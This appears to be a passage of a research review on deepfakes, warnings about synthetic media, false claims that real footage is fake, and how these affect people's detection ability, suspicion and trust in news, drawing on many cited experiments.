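The two sides may disagree less about discrimination than their conclusions suggest. In Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's reanalysis, discrimination did not fall in any of the eight groups that played a game. On a simple average, it rose by about 0.02 in those groups, compared with almost nothing in the control groups. That gain would mean that in 100 pairs of one true and one false headline, players ranked the true one higher about two more times than before. Experiments with 50 or 100 players will usually miss such a small gain, while an analysis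 of 37,000 people can find it.

The disagreement over suspicion is harder to explain. On the same simple average, bias rose by about 0.15 among players and 0.04 in the control groups, but Simchon and colleagues found no increase. Their analysis also covers videos, which may cause less suspicion than games. An earlier meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues also found that inoculation improved discernment overall. However, Seabrooke and colleagues point out that in the game studies included in both that meta-analysis and the 2023 reanalysis, inoculation mostly seemed to make real news less credible too.

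Inoculation probably improves people's judgment of misleading news a little. Games without feedback may also make people more suspicious of true news, and most of the evidence that they don't comes from the games' developers. Seabrooke and colleagues suggest three reasons why the game Bad News doesn't improve people's ability to tell true news from false, and two of them also apply to lessons on AI images. The game spends little time on what reliable news looks like, and reputable newspapers sometimes use the features it warns about, such as polarizing language, just as real photographs can contain the odd shadows and smooth skin that lessons on AI images warn about.

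### Lessons that stay useful and lessons that expire

The memory account probably applies to lessons about synthetic media, since people can forget a list of artifacts as easily as a list of rhetorical tricks. But they can also remember a lesson long after it has stopped being useful.

Roozenbeek and colleagues taught people in 2022 about techniques such as scapegoating, which means blaming a person or group for a problem they didn't cause. A video that blames immigrants for a housing shortage uses this technique whether the speech in it is real or generated, so people who forget the lesson can watch the same inoculation video again years later. A lesson on rendering errors has to be updated as well as repeated.

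Reminding people of an old flaw may achieve very little if newer generators rarely produce it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 in 100 fakes have a certain flaw, and people who have just been taught about it notice it every time. A year later, they have forgotten enough to notice it only half the time, and only 2 in 100 new fakes have it, so the lesson helps them catch 1 fake in 100. A booster that fully restored their memory would raise this to 2. When National Geographic repeated the advice about blinking in 2023, it was in effect giving readers a booster for a cue that had stopped working.

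Lessons about rhetorical techniques last longer, but they cover less of the problem. The picture of the damaged bridge in Lancaster contained no accusation or argument, so even someone who remembered every inoculation video perfectly would have found no technique in it to recognize.

Tests may also have acted as boosters in studies of AI images. Guo and colleagues found little decline after five months, Geissler and colleagues found that about half the benefit remained after two weeks, and people who took the DISCERN-AI lesson still did better than chance after 20 days. In all three studies, people took a test soon after the lesson and again later. Geissler and colleagues found that the first test didn't help people who had no lesson, but a test might still strengthen a recent lesson, as it seems to have done with the inoculation video. Most people who read a guide to spotting AI images are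 never tested on it, so they may forget it faster than these participants did. Researchers could check this by giving everyone the lesson, testing half of them straight away, and testing everyone after a month.

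## Warnings about deepfakes and doubt about real video

A generic warning about deepfakes describes no specific flaw or rhetorical trick, so people have little to forget and better generators can't make it obsolete. But it gives them no way to tell a fake from a real video. Someone who takes the warning seriously may examine videos more closely, or may just believe less of what they see.

### A warning above a politician's video

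*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two preregistered experiments run online with Americans in 2020. In the first, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. To make the deepfake, the researchers trained face-swapping software on another video of the same actor and laid the resulting face over the original.

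Half of each group also saw a warning above the video. They read that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes, and that a computer could now make people appear "to say things they've never said". Nothing in the warning suggested that this video was fake.

At the end of the survey, people rated, from −3 to 3, how strongly they agreed that a computer had doctored or faked the video. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake (from −0.4 to 0.1) and by 0.73 points for the real recording. The deepfake's rating rose less, when it should have risen more if the warning had helped people detect the fake, although chance could explain the difference between the two increases.

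The second experiment used a real clip of the Republican Mitt Romney from a 2002 debate, in which he promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The researchers chose it because the position was unusual for his party and not widely known. For ethical reasons, they did not make a deepfake of him. Among 1,925 people who knew Romney was a Republican, the same warning raised the rating by 0.26 points.

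| Video | Warning | Disagreed that it was a deepfake | Neither | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of the actor | No | 43.7% | 32.1% | 24.2% |
| Deepfake of the actor | Yes | 25.7% | 38.9% | 35.4% |
| Real video of Romney | No | 29.9% | 45.9% | 24.2% |
| Real video of Romney | Yes | 24.8% | 40.6% | 34.6% |

With the warning, the share of people who called the video a deepfake rose by about 11 percentage points for the fake and 10 for the real clip of Romney. The videos and participants differed, but the pattern is what one would expect if the warning only made people more suspicious. Everyone who saw the real clip had just watched Romney say he had supported women's access to abortion, but the share who answered "true" when asked whether he had ever done so was 14.1 percentage points lower among those who had seen the warning.

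Warnings may have failed to improve detection because the deepfake gave viewers little to find. It showed the actor wearing a copy of his own face, and even unwarned viewers couldn't tell it from the original. The experiments are much better evidence that warnings increase doubt, with effects of d = 0.5 and 0.2 for the two real videos. How long this doubt lasts is unknown, because the warning appeared directly above the clip. Most people hear about deepfakes in the news and may not see a political video until days later. Ternovski and colleagues point out that the effect might have faded by then, or that repeated news coverage might have made it stronger.

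More detailed warnings don't necessarily work better. *Unmasking Illusions* (2024) reports that telling people about artifacts and the harm deepfakes can do did not significantly affect how well they detected audiovisual deepfakes, though the forewarned participants seemed more confident. But according to the review *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, Bozkir and colleagues found that leading people to expect synthetic faces improved some of their classifications.

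### Noticing a deepfake without being told

In most detection experiments, people know that some of the material is fake. Ivory and colleagues caution that detection may be substantially worse when nobody has prompted people to be suspicious.

In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, 1,093 people in the UK took part in a test using short clips of the actor Tom Cruise. Without a warning, one group watched five real clips, and another watched four of the same clips and a high-quality deepfake. When asked afterward whether anything had seemed out of the ordinary, 34.1% of the group that saw only real clips said yes, compared with 32.9% of the group that saw the deepfake. In *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), 2,016 people each watched two videos before being told about deepfakes and guessing which videos were fake. They mistook 1,429 deepfakes for real videos, about 72% of those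 they saw.

A third group in the Tom Cruise experiment saw the same clips as the second group, but first read that at least one of the five was a deepfake. Only 21.6% selected the deepfake alone. The rest selected either several clips or a single genuine one. Among people who selected just one clip, 60.7% chose a genuine video.

The 78.4% figure is the share of people who mistook at least one genuine clip for a deepfake, and some of them may also have selected the real deepfake. The test was demanding because people had to judge all five clips correctly. The researchers calculate that someone who is right about each video 65% of the time would do this only about 12% of the time. Among people who selected just one clip, 39.3% picked the deepfake, about twice the rate expected by chance, so they had some ability to spot it, though most still chose a genuine clip.

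The experiment can't show how many of these false accusations the warning caused, because the unwarned groups answered a different question. The words "at least one" may also have encouraged people to select several clips. In the unwarned groups, people who already knew about deepfakes were about 12 percentage points more likely to report something odd, but seeing the deepfake made no significant difference to how often they did so. In the warned group, people with this knowledge were no better than others at identifying the deepfake. Prior knowledge seems to have been linked more to suspicion than to skill at spotting deepfakes, though the researchers did not assign it at random.

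### Rare fakes and distracted viewers

Laboratory tests also tend to contain many fakes and require people's full attention. *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility* (Josephs, Fosco and Oliva, 2024) tested what happens when such conditions change. About 180 people in each condition judged silent clips of faces and learned after each answer whether they were right. In the standard version, half of the clips were deepfakes and people could take as long as they liked. Each of the other versions made one change: only a fifth of the clips were deepfakes, the clips lasted two seconds, viewers had to count odd digits that appeared on the video, or heavy compression blurred the picture.

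| Condition | Fakes called fake | Real videos called fake | d′ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 28% | 1.29 | −0.01 |
| Fakes rare | 55% | 16% | 1.19 | 0.48 |
| Two-second clips | 65% | 28% | 1.04 | 0.11 |
| Counting digits | 67% | 31% | 1.03 | 0.03 |
| Blurred video | 66% | 40% | 0.67 | −0.08 |

(The paper prints a d′ of 4.57 for blurred video, which must be a slip. The value here comes from the two rates.)

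People caught fewer fakes in every difficult condition. Distraction, short clips and blurring made them worse at telling real from fake. When fakes were rare, people could still tell the two apart about as well, but feedback let them learn that most clips were real, so they began to require stronger evidence before calling one fake. They then missed many more fakes, but also called far fewer real clips fake.

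That adjustment was sensible, because with one clip in five fake, the more trusting group got about 78% of its answers right, compared with about 72% if it had kept the standard group's hit and false-alarm rates. Josephs and colleagues reasonably conclude that laboratory studies underestimate how many deepfakes people miss in ordinary browsing. Those studies may also overestimate how often people reject real videos when most of what they see is authentic. A distracted person looking at a feed with few fakes would probably have lower sensitivity and a strong lean towards "real", but the experiment did not test distraction and rare fakes together.

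### A confession that viewers know is fake

Viewers who are warned that a specific video is fake may still use it as evidence, even though they no longer have to spot the fake themselves. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, which reports three preregistered experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people.

The first two experiments used a minute of what looked like hidden-camera footage, in which John Carter, a fictional local official, sits in a bar and admits to taking a bribe. The researchers made a real version with an actor, a deepfake with another actor's face, and a control version in which slot-machine noise covers the incriminating words. Participants rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 ("definitely not") to 3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 labeled "impossible to say".

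In the first experiment, people who read beforehand that the video was a deepfake gave an average guilt rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 for people who saw the control version. The average was also 0.87 among the 52 of 75 warned participants who said they believed the video was fake, so doubt about the warning doesn't seem to explain the result. More than half of these 52 explained their answer by referring to what Carter said in the video.

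The third experiment replaced Carter with a vegan influencer who seems to confess to eating meat, and used generative AI instead of a face swap to make the deepfake. A specific warning reduced the video's influence but didn't eliminate it. People who saw the real version without a warning gave an average rating of 2.00 when asked whether somebody had seen her eating a burger. The average was 1.04 among people who saw the deepfake with the specific warning, and 0.67 among the 30 who accepted that the video was fake.

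Clark and Lewandowsky themselves raise a possible objection. Carter, the influencer and their story are invented, so some participants may have treated the confession as part of the plot, much as people watching a film judge whether a character is guilty. The written explanations gave no sign of this, but the experiments can't rule it out.

PsyPost reports a similar result for fabricated videos of politicians. Fact-checks made viewers less likely to believe the footage was real, but didn't repair the damage to the politicians' reputations. The negative feelings had largely faded by the end of the week, so a fake that people have recognized may do less lasting harm than an immediate test suggests.

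### The generic warning and the genuine recording

The second of the three experiments also included a generic warning that deepfake videos exist, with a brief explanation of what they are. Each of the six groups in the table had between 34 and 40 people. Both ratings run from −3 to 3.

| Warning | Guilt, deepfake | Guilt, genuine recording | Belief that the deepfake was fake | Belief that the genuine recording was fake |
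|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Generic | 0.73 | 1.49 | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 | 1.88 | 0.97 |

The generic warning lowered guilt ratings for the deepfake about as much as the specific warning did, but it did not make people more likely to think the video was fake. It also lowered guilt ratings for the genuine recording, by 0.69 points, without making people more likely to think it was fake.

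People can apparently discount an authentic recording without calling it fake. Most of the training studies would miss that effect because they only had participants judge whether media was real or fake. In a trial, a juror might accept that a video was probably genuine and still give it too little weight. University of Colorado Boulder (2025) quotes one expert's concern that if lawyers keep presenting real footage as fake, jurors will give authentic footage "little or no weight".

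However, the experiment asked participants to rate Carter's guilt, not how far they trusted the recording or videos in general. Some may have become more cautious about judging a man from a minute of conversation in a bar, whether or not the recording was real. They also had none of the testimony a court could provide about who made the video or how it reached the public. In a September 2023 mock trial that used a real video of an airstrike in Yemen, jurors generally took such footage to be authentic, according to the Academy of Social Sciences' *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*.

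The table also shows that the generic warning lowered guilt ratings by 1.41 points for the deepfake, twice as much as for the genuine recording. People rated the two almost identically before the warning, but rated the deepfake 0.76 points lower afterward. More hopefully, some viewers may have used the warning to look more critically at the fake. But a rough calculation from the published statistics gives a p-value of about 0.09 for this change, so it could easily be chance.

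The 95% confidence interval for the warning's effect on belief that Carter's genuine recording was fake runs from −0.82 to 0.07 standard deviations. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Ternovski and colleagues, who used a similar warning with real videos and found increases of 0.5 and 0.2, both outside that interval. Perhaps people were already unsure about hidden-camera footage, so a reminder about deepfakes added little. A warning might raise more suspicion of an ordinary political speech.

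### Discrediting a fake witness

In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a specific warning would work better if viewers also had reasons to distrust the person on screen. Each of their two experiments had 1,250 participants in the UK. Everyone read about a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver, while a control group saw no video.

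In the first experiment, the witness spoke with either a British or an Indian accent. The researchers expected prejudice against foreign accents to make the Indian accent less credible. In the second, a voiceover introduced the witness as either a respected doctor or a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The table uses partial η² to show the size of each effect on how guilty people thought the politician was. Partial η² is the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains, after excluding the variation explained by other factors.

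| Experiment | Warning | Accent or reputation | Combination of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accent | 0.126 (F = 144.36) | 0.010 (F = 9.90) | 0.001 (F = 1.15) |
| Reputation | 0.060 (F = 62.77) | 0.103 (F = 113.68) | 0.013 (F = 12.98) |

The warning reduced perceived guilt in both experiments, but people who saw the video always rated the politician as more guilty than the control group did. Unexpectedly, people found the Indian-accented witness slightly more believable. Spearing and colleagues suggest that British viewers may be better at hearing flaws in an artificial British voice.

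A bad reputation lowered guilt ratings more than the warning did, although it made people no more likely to think that the video was fake. If viewers fully accepted the warning, the witness's honesty shouldn't have mattered, because she never said the words. The warning also had a much smaller effect when the witness had a bad reputation (0.010) than when she had a good one (0.064). Together, the warning and the bad reputation removed only about half of the influence that the video had when viewers saw the respected doctor without a warning.

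Warned participants also rated the voiceover as less reliable, although the warning was about the video. Doubt about a fake may therefore spread to information that comes with it. But the researchers showed only one video, so they could not test whether people would also doubt an unrelated, authentic one.

### When added doubt is reasonable

Warnings seem to change people's willingness to believe a video more readily than their ability to tell real from fake. Improving that ability probably requires teaching as well, as Huang and Hu found when they compared a warning with detection tips. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding generic warnings.

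One reply is that a greater willingness to doubt isn't necessarily a mistake. If fakes have become common and people haven't noticed, they believe too much of what they see, and a warning could correct this even if it taught them nothing about artifacts. Whether it does depends on the base rate, meaning the share of videos that are fake. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* gives the formula for the chance that a video is fake once a viewer has judged it fake:

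P(fake, given "fake") = hp / [hp + f(1 − p)]

Here p is the base rate of fakes, h is the hit rate (fakes called fake) and f is the false-alarm rate (real videos called fake). The standard group in the experiment by Josephs and colleagues had h = 0.73 and f = 0.28. If half of all videos are fake, a "fake" verdict from a viewer with these rates is right 72% of the time. If one in five is fake, the verdict is right 39% of the time, and if one in a hundred is fake, about 3%.

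To see when extra suspicion pays, compare this group with the more trusting one, which had h = 0.55 and f = 0.16. The suspicious viewers catch 18 more of every 100 fakes, but also reject 12 more of every 100 real videos. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, suspicion is worthwhile when

0.18p > 0.12(1 − p)

which means that more than 40% of videos must be fake. The warning that Ternovski and colleagues tested needs an even higher base rate. It led about 11 more people in 100 to call the deepfake fake and about 10 more in 100 to call the real clip of Romney fake. On those figures, the added doubt pays only if about 48% of videos are fake. Political deepfakes were still fairly uncommon in 2020, so the warning probably made people's judgments worse overall.

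The answer changes if missing a fake does more harm than rejecting a real video. Suppose it does ten times as much harm, perhaps because a viewer might send money to a scammer. For the two groups studied by Josephs and colleagues, extra suspicion then reduces total harm when more than about 6% of videos are fake. If only 1% are fake, a missed fake would have to be about 66 times as harmful as a wrongly rejected real video for extra suspicion to help.

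The relevant base rate is how often videos of the same kind are fake. A large share of online ads in which a celebrity recommends an investment could be fake, while almost all footage on an established broadcaster's website is real. A generic warning gives people no reason to treat these differently. A more useful warning would cover where fakes are common and what to check there, such as whether the celebrity's own account has posted the same ad.

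The calculation also assumes that people must accept or reject each video on the spot. Someone who can check the source first may lose only a little time by doubting a real video. Even a fairly low base rate of fakes can therefore justify a check, but rejecting a video without checking requires much stronger grounds.

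## Being fooled, false accusations and trust in the news

Most people have never had a lesson on synthetic media. They learn about it by falling for a fake, hearing someone call a video fake, or reading that nobody can tell real from fake anymore. These experiences could change whether people believe a particular real clip, how credible they find video in general, how confident they are in their own judgment, and how much they trust news organizations. Researchers often call all four "trust", but an experience can lower one without changing another.

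### Finding out that a clip was fake

In *After Deception*, Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2025) presented 951 people in Germany with either a deepfake or authentic news material, as audio, ordinary video or 360-degree video, which lets viewers look around in every direction. They measured how credible people found audio-visual media, and how well people thought they could tell real from fake, before and after telling those who had seen a deepfake that it was fake.

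After the reveal, people who had been given a deepfake rated media as less credible than before, whatever the deepfake's format. Ratings did not fall among people who had been given authentic material, so answering the same questions twice can't explain the drop. The similarity between formats suggests a general reaction to being fooled, since even audio deepfakes lowered ratings, and they can't teach people to look for visual flaws in hands or shadows.

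By contrast, participants' confidence in their ability to tell real from fake changed even among those who had seen only authentic material. Perhaps taking part in a study about deepfakes is enough to make people reconsider their skill, whether or not they have been fooled.

The comparison covers the moments just before and after the reveal, so it can't show how long the loss of credibility lasts. It also doesn't show whether people became too doubtful, which depends on how they treat real recordings afterward.

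An experiment in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* comes closer to measuring that. The researchers gave 200 people ten real and fabricated speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, as text, sound, silent video or video with sound. They asked participants only what came to mind, then counted the comments that expressed suspicion that a speech was fake. Everyone also watched an obviously flawed deepfake in which a man's face and glasses change shape, and 86.5% noticed that something was wrong. A random half saw it before the speeches and the rest afterward.

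Seeing the flawed deepfake beforehand raised suspicion of fabricated speeches by 7.4 percentage points and of real speeches by 6.3. Only the increase for real speeches was clearly larger than chance would explain. It was also proportionally large, since people overall voiced suspicion about just 6% of the real videos with sound. One bad fake seems to have made people warier of speeches in general, as lessons that show only flawed faces sometimes do. The speeches followed within minutes, so the effect may have been brief.

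### Seeing what generators can do

Learning how easy it is to make a deceptive fake can also make people suspicious, even if they haven't encountered one. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 897 Canadian adults to watch one of two short videos or no video. One video showed how ChatGPT and Midjourney could produce a false article and picture about Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. The other showed the same tools making a poem and a picture about a car made of potatoes. Neither video explained how to recognize AI-generated material.

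Participants then looked at four genuine and four AI-made news items, each with a headline and a picture, and said whether each event had ever occurred. The table gives each group's average sensitivity (d′) and criterion (C). A negative C means the group leaned towards answering "fake".

| Video | d′ | C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| AI art | about 0.2 | −0.19 |
| AI disinformation | 0.14 | −0.22 |

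(The paper prints a d′ of 0.52 for the art group, which lies outside its own confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.38. The table uses the middle of that interval.)

Neither video made people noticeably better at telling true news from false, and all three groups scored close to chance. Tulin and colleagues also report that the disinformation video made people more likely to call news fake, whether or not it was genuine. The increase works out to about four percentage points.

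That increase is less certain than it looks, because the analysis seems to treat each person's eight answers as if they came from eight different people, which exaggerates the amount of evidence. When the researchers calculated one bias score per person, chance could explain the differences between the three groups (p = 0.117). The result is in the same direction as those from the experiments with warnings above political videos, but it is weaker evidence.

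Participants reacted more strongly to the disinformation video in their written comments than in their behavior. Most reported feeling scared and no longer knowing "what to believe anymore". If their answers changed by only a few points, a survey that asks people whether AI has made them doubt the news could greatly overstate how often they reject a true story. People who had never heard of generative AI before the study called more of the news fake than people who had.

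### A false fact-check of a real speech

Calling a real video fake is a more direct way to damage belief in it. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed Dutch participants an authentic video in which Frans Timmermans, then a senior European Commission official, argued for the European Union's climate plans. Some then read an invented fact-check that either alleged the video contained inaccurate claims or called it a deepfake made by the "climate lobby".

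Three days later, participants rated the video again, and some read an accusation for the first time. The analysis covers the 788 people who took part both times.

Both accusations made the video less credible, by similar amounts. The published tests don't give the size of the effect in points, but in a pretest with 108 people the average rating was 4.37 out of 7 without a fact-check, 3.84 after the charge of inaccuracy and 3.78 after the deepfake charge. Participants found the deepfake charge less believable than the charge of inaccuracy, but it reduced the video's credibility about as much, so an accusation apparently can make people unsure without convincing them.

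The accusations did not change support for the climate plans, either immediately or three days later. One sentence in the paper suggests a lasting effect on policy support, but the tests show none. Viewers could think less of the video without changing their opinion of the policy, perhaps because they had formed that opinion long before from other information.

Hameleers and Marquart expected people who didn't consider climate change urgent to be the most willing to accept an attack on the video. In the first session, however, the groups' ratings differed most among people who did consider it urgent. They may have had more trust in the video to lose, since a fact-check that discredits a speaker changes little for people who already disbelieve that speaker.

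Three days later, people who had seen an accusation in the first session still rated the video as less credible than people who had never seen one did. This is some of the only evidence that doubt about a real video lasts beyond a single session, but the comparison group had only about 80 participants, judging by how many people rated the fact-checks. That group had also rated the video higher in the first session than another group that had received the same treatment up to that point. Part of the apparent lasting effect may therefore be due to the comparison group's ratings being high by chance.

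A late accusation also worked. People who first saw the fact-check three days after watching the video rated it lower than people who had read the fact-check straight away. Ratings drifted down over the three days even without an accusation, which probably explains part of the difference, but there is no sign that having time to absorb the video made people less receptive to the accusation.

### Politicians who call real evidence fake

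The false fact-check appeared to come from a neutral party. The same accusation might be less effective from a politician denying a scandal, who has an obvious reason to lie. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested this in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Some participants read about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each main party, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Others watched the footage.

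The politician then either gave no response or falsely dismissed the evidence. One kind of dismissal appealed to general uncertainty and, according to Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, included the line "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". The other blamed political opponents and tried to rally supporters. The table shows how much each dismissal raised support for the politician, in standard deviations, in the two experiments that used both text and video.

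| Dismissal | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Blaming opponents | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

This benefit, the liar's dividend, was therefore consistent for written reports. In the 2021 experiment, about 44% of people who read about a scandal with no response from the politician said they would not support that politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read either dismissal. With video, only one of four comparisons showed a clear benefit.

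The wording may partly explain the gap between text and video. The politician only had to deny a story after a written report, but after a video had to make the bigger claim that somebody had manufactured a deepfake. The timing also matters, because both experiments came before polished AI video was widely available. In early 2021, 22% of participants had not heard of programs that produce fake video, compared with 8% in late 2022.

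Schiff and colleagues also compared the appeal to uncertainty with other responses to a written scandal. It gained the politician more support than an apology, and at least as much as a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation. If a plain denial does nearly as well, much of the liar's dividend may come from denying the charge, which politicians could do long before deepfakes existed.

People did not always have to disbelieve the scandal to forgive it. In most of the experiments, the dismissals had no clear effect on belief in the story. A difference appeared only in the last experiment, when the researchers asked whether the politician "really said" the words. Belief was 44% with no response and about 35% after a dismissal. The researchers think their earlier questions may have been ambiguous, since "the story" could have meant the scandal or the politician's version of it.

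A newer experiment did find an advantage for politicians who dismiss real video as fake. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, and told them to imagine a social media post alleging that the politician was drunk. Participants then read the politician's response, which was either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales.

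| Rating | Politician | After the apology | After the deepfake claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability | First | 2.97 | 4.39 |
| | Second | 3.01 | 4.07 |
| Video seems manipulated | First | 4.09 | 5.21 |
| | Second | 3.32 | 4.12 |

The deepfake claim made people about a point more inclined to think that the real video was manipulated. The leadership ratings are harder to interpret, because nobody saw the clip without a response from the politician. By accepting blame, the apology could have seemed to confirm that the politician was drunk at work. The gap of more than a point in these ratings could therefore mean that lying helped, that apologizing hurt, or both.

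The researchers' own analysis gives some support to the second possibility. Only about 0.2 points of the 1.22-point advantage in leadership ratings came from a stronger belief that the video was fake. The other point must have another explanation, and the damage done by the apology is an obvious candidate. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict Schiff and colleagues, who compared dismissing a video with staying silent.

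General trust in the media did not fall in either set of experiments. Grohmann and colleagues could easily have missed a modest effect with 182 people, but Schiff and colleagues had thousands and also found no drop. However, only 23% to 33% of the people in Schiff and colleagues' experiments who saw no dismissal trusted the media, which left less room for a fall. Grohmann and colleagues also found that participants who thought the clip was fake tended to trust the media less (r = −0.20). Since the claim itself didn't lower trust, this may be mostly because people who already distrusted the media were quicker to accept that a video was fake.

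### What real cases can show

People outside experiments do dismiss authentic footage as AI, as they did with Netanyahu's press conference in March 2026. Hameleers and Marquart describe a similar case from March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine. An authentic video of Putin contained a glitch as his hand moved towards a microphone, and supporters of Ukraine called the video a deepfake and Putin a hologram. In both cases, the people who spread the accusation cited an odd-looking hand as evidence, and the footage showed a leader at war.

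Neither case shows that knowing about AI caused the disbelief, because people who want to reject footage can find other objections, as some of Netanyahu's doubters did. Schiff and colleagues recount that in 2017, before AI could produce convincing news photographs, Spain's foreign minister responded to images of police violence in Catalonia by talking of "fake photos". The possibility of AI fakery may give people a more plausible reason to dismiss footage they would have rejected anyway, or it may lead people to doubt footage they would otherwise have believed. Telling these apart requires a comparison group, to show what the same people would have thought without the accusation.

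The consequences of a case are just as hard to establish. Schiff and colleagues mention Gabon, where an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped set off a failed military coup. But soldiers who attempt a coup usually have several reasons, and nobody can test whether the soldiers in Gabon would have acted without the allegation. Collecting more cases wouldn't solve the problem, because journalists are more likely to notice and report this kind of dismissal when AI is in the news.

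### The share of fakes that people see

If synthetic media become more common, people might grow suspicious simply because they see more of them. Another experiment in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* tested this with 1,006 participants. Each judged 20 political speeches, of which either 4 or 16 were fabricated. They did not learn the proportion, or whether their answers were right, until the end.

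The proportion of fakes made little difference to overall accuracy, but people who saw mostly fakes were slightly less suspicious. They were 7.2 percentage points more accurate on real speeches and 5.8 points less accurate on fabricated ones, because they answered "fake" less often for both. The researchers suggest that people don't expect so many fakes and hesitate to keep giving that answer.

In the experiment by Josephs and colleagues, by contrast, feedback after each clip made people more trusting when fakes were rare. The difference suggests that the number of fakes in a feed changes people's habits mainly when they find out which items were fake. Convincing fakes that nobody exposes may deceive people without making them more suspicious, while a few that become famous could increase doubt much more.

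A high share of falsehoods can still damage trust in the news. In *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust* (Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian, 2024), 2,735 Americans rated the accuracy of true and false headlines in two experiments. Each person saw about 18 headlines, of which between 3 and 15 (17% to 83%) were false. People who saw a higher proportion of false headlines trusted the news less afterward and were more overconfident. An early draft of the paper had emphasized skepticism in judging news instead of overconfidence, so the loss of trust is the more consistent finding.

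These two results are compatible because one concerns judgments of individual speeches and the other concerns trust in news generally. Someone can come to trust the news less without changing how they judge the next item. Altay and colleagues also used headlines, not video, and very few people get news that is 83% false. The experiment shows that a high rate of false news can lower trust, but not how much trust falls at the much lower rates found in ordinary life.

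Studies that follow the same people over time are closer to ordinary life. *Misinformation in action* (2020) combined repeated surveys with records of what people did online. People who encountered more fake news had less trust in mainstream media, whatever their party. But moderates and conservatives who encountered more of it had more confidence in political institutions, apparently because their side was in power.

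Repeated surveys help show which change came first, but they don't rule out other explanations. Someone losing faith in newspapers may start visiting unreliable sites, and an election campaign could increase both distrust and the supply of fake news. The study also predates the spread of generative AI. It covers misleading news sites whose articles may attack the mainstream press directly, while a deepfake of a celebrity selling an investment contains no such attack.

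### A hard quiz for newspaper readers

Much of the worry about synthetic media is that people who can't tell real from fake will give up on the news. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment that, unusually, measured what people did as well as what they said. The researchers worked with *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper. In February and March 2025, 17,199 of its readers, 94% of them subscribers, took a short picture quiz.

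A random half of the participants saw three pairs of pictures, each with one real and one AI-generated picture, and had to say whether the left, the right, both or neither was made with AI. They got 28% of the answers right, and more than a third got all three wrong. The other half saw real pictures and had to say in which countries they were taken. They got 88% right. The AI quiz taught no cues, so it mainly showed participants how poorly people do at the task.

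The researchers could link about 6,000 participants to records of their visits and subscriptions. The table shows results from both the survey and those records, using figures Campante and colleagues presented in July 2026. The two trust figures are calculated from the published averages.

| Outcome | Effect of the AI quiz |
|---|---|
| Concern about misinformation | Up 0.31 standard deviations |
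| Trust in *Süddeutsche Zeitung* | Down about 0.06 standard deviations |
| Trust in six news sources combined | Down about 0.09 standard deviations |
| Daily visits to the newspaper's site, first three days | Up 2.5% |
| Still subscribed after five months | Up 1.2 percentage points |

The quiz made readers much more worried and very slightly less trusting, even of the newspaper that sent it. Yet they then visited the newspaper's site more often, and fewer of them cancelled their subscriptions. Their survey answers about worry and trust would have suggested fewer visits and more cancellations, and the amount they said they were willing to pay did not change.

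Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which people want accurate information and AI makes every source less reliable, but some more than others. To use invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks 95% of a newspaper's pictures and 80% of those on social media are genuine. After the quiz, the reader lowers these estimates to 93% and 65%. The reader now trusts both sources less but has more reason to turn to the newspaper, because its lead has grown from 15 to 28 points.

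The survey gives this explanation only weak support. On a scale from 0 to 3, trust fell by 0.02 for *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and by 0.05 for Instagram and the tabloid *Bild*, so the gap widened by only 0.03 points. Two experiments in *How news coverage of misinformation shapes perceptions and trust* fit the general idea better. Stories about misinformation, which mostly blame social media, made people trust news on social media less and print news more.

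The changes in behavior were small and came at different times. After the first five days, the increase in visits could no longer be clearly distinguished from chance. The difference in subscriptions was not clear after two months but grew over the next three, to roughly 37 fewer cancellations among about 3,000 people who had taken the AI quiz. Chance is an unlikely explanation (p ≈ 0.01), but it is unclear how a quiz with no clear effect on visits after five days would affect cancellations months later. Subscribers may think about a newspaper's value mainly when a payment is due.

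The fall in stated trust may not have lasted. In a follow-up survey of a different sample of 1,683 people in February 2026, the quiz had no detectable effect on trust or on concern about misinformation. However, this survey could hardly have detected a fall in trust in *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, because almost everyone who answered gave the newspaper full marks (the average rating was 2.997 out of 3).

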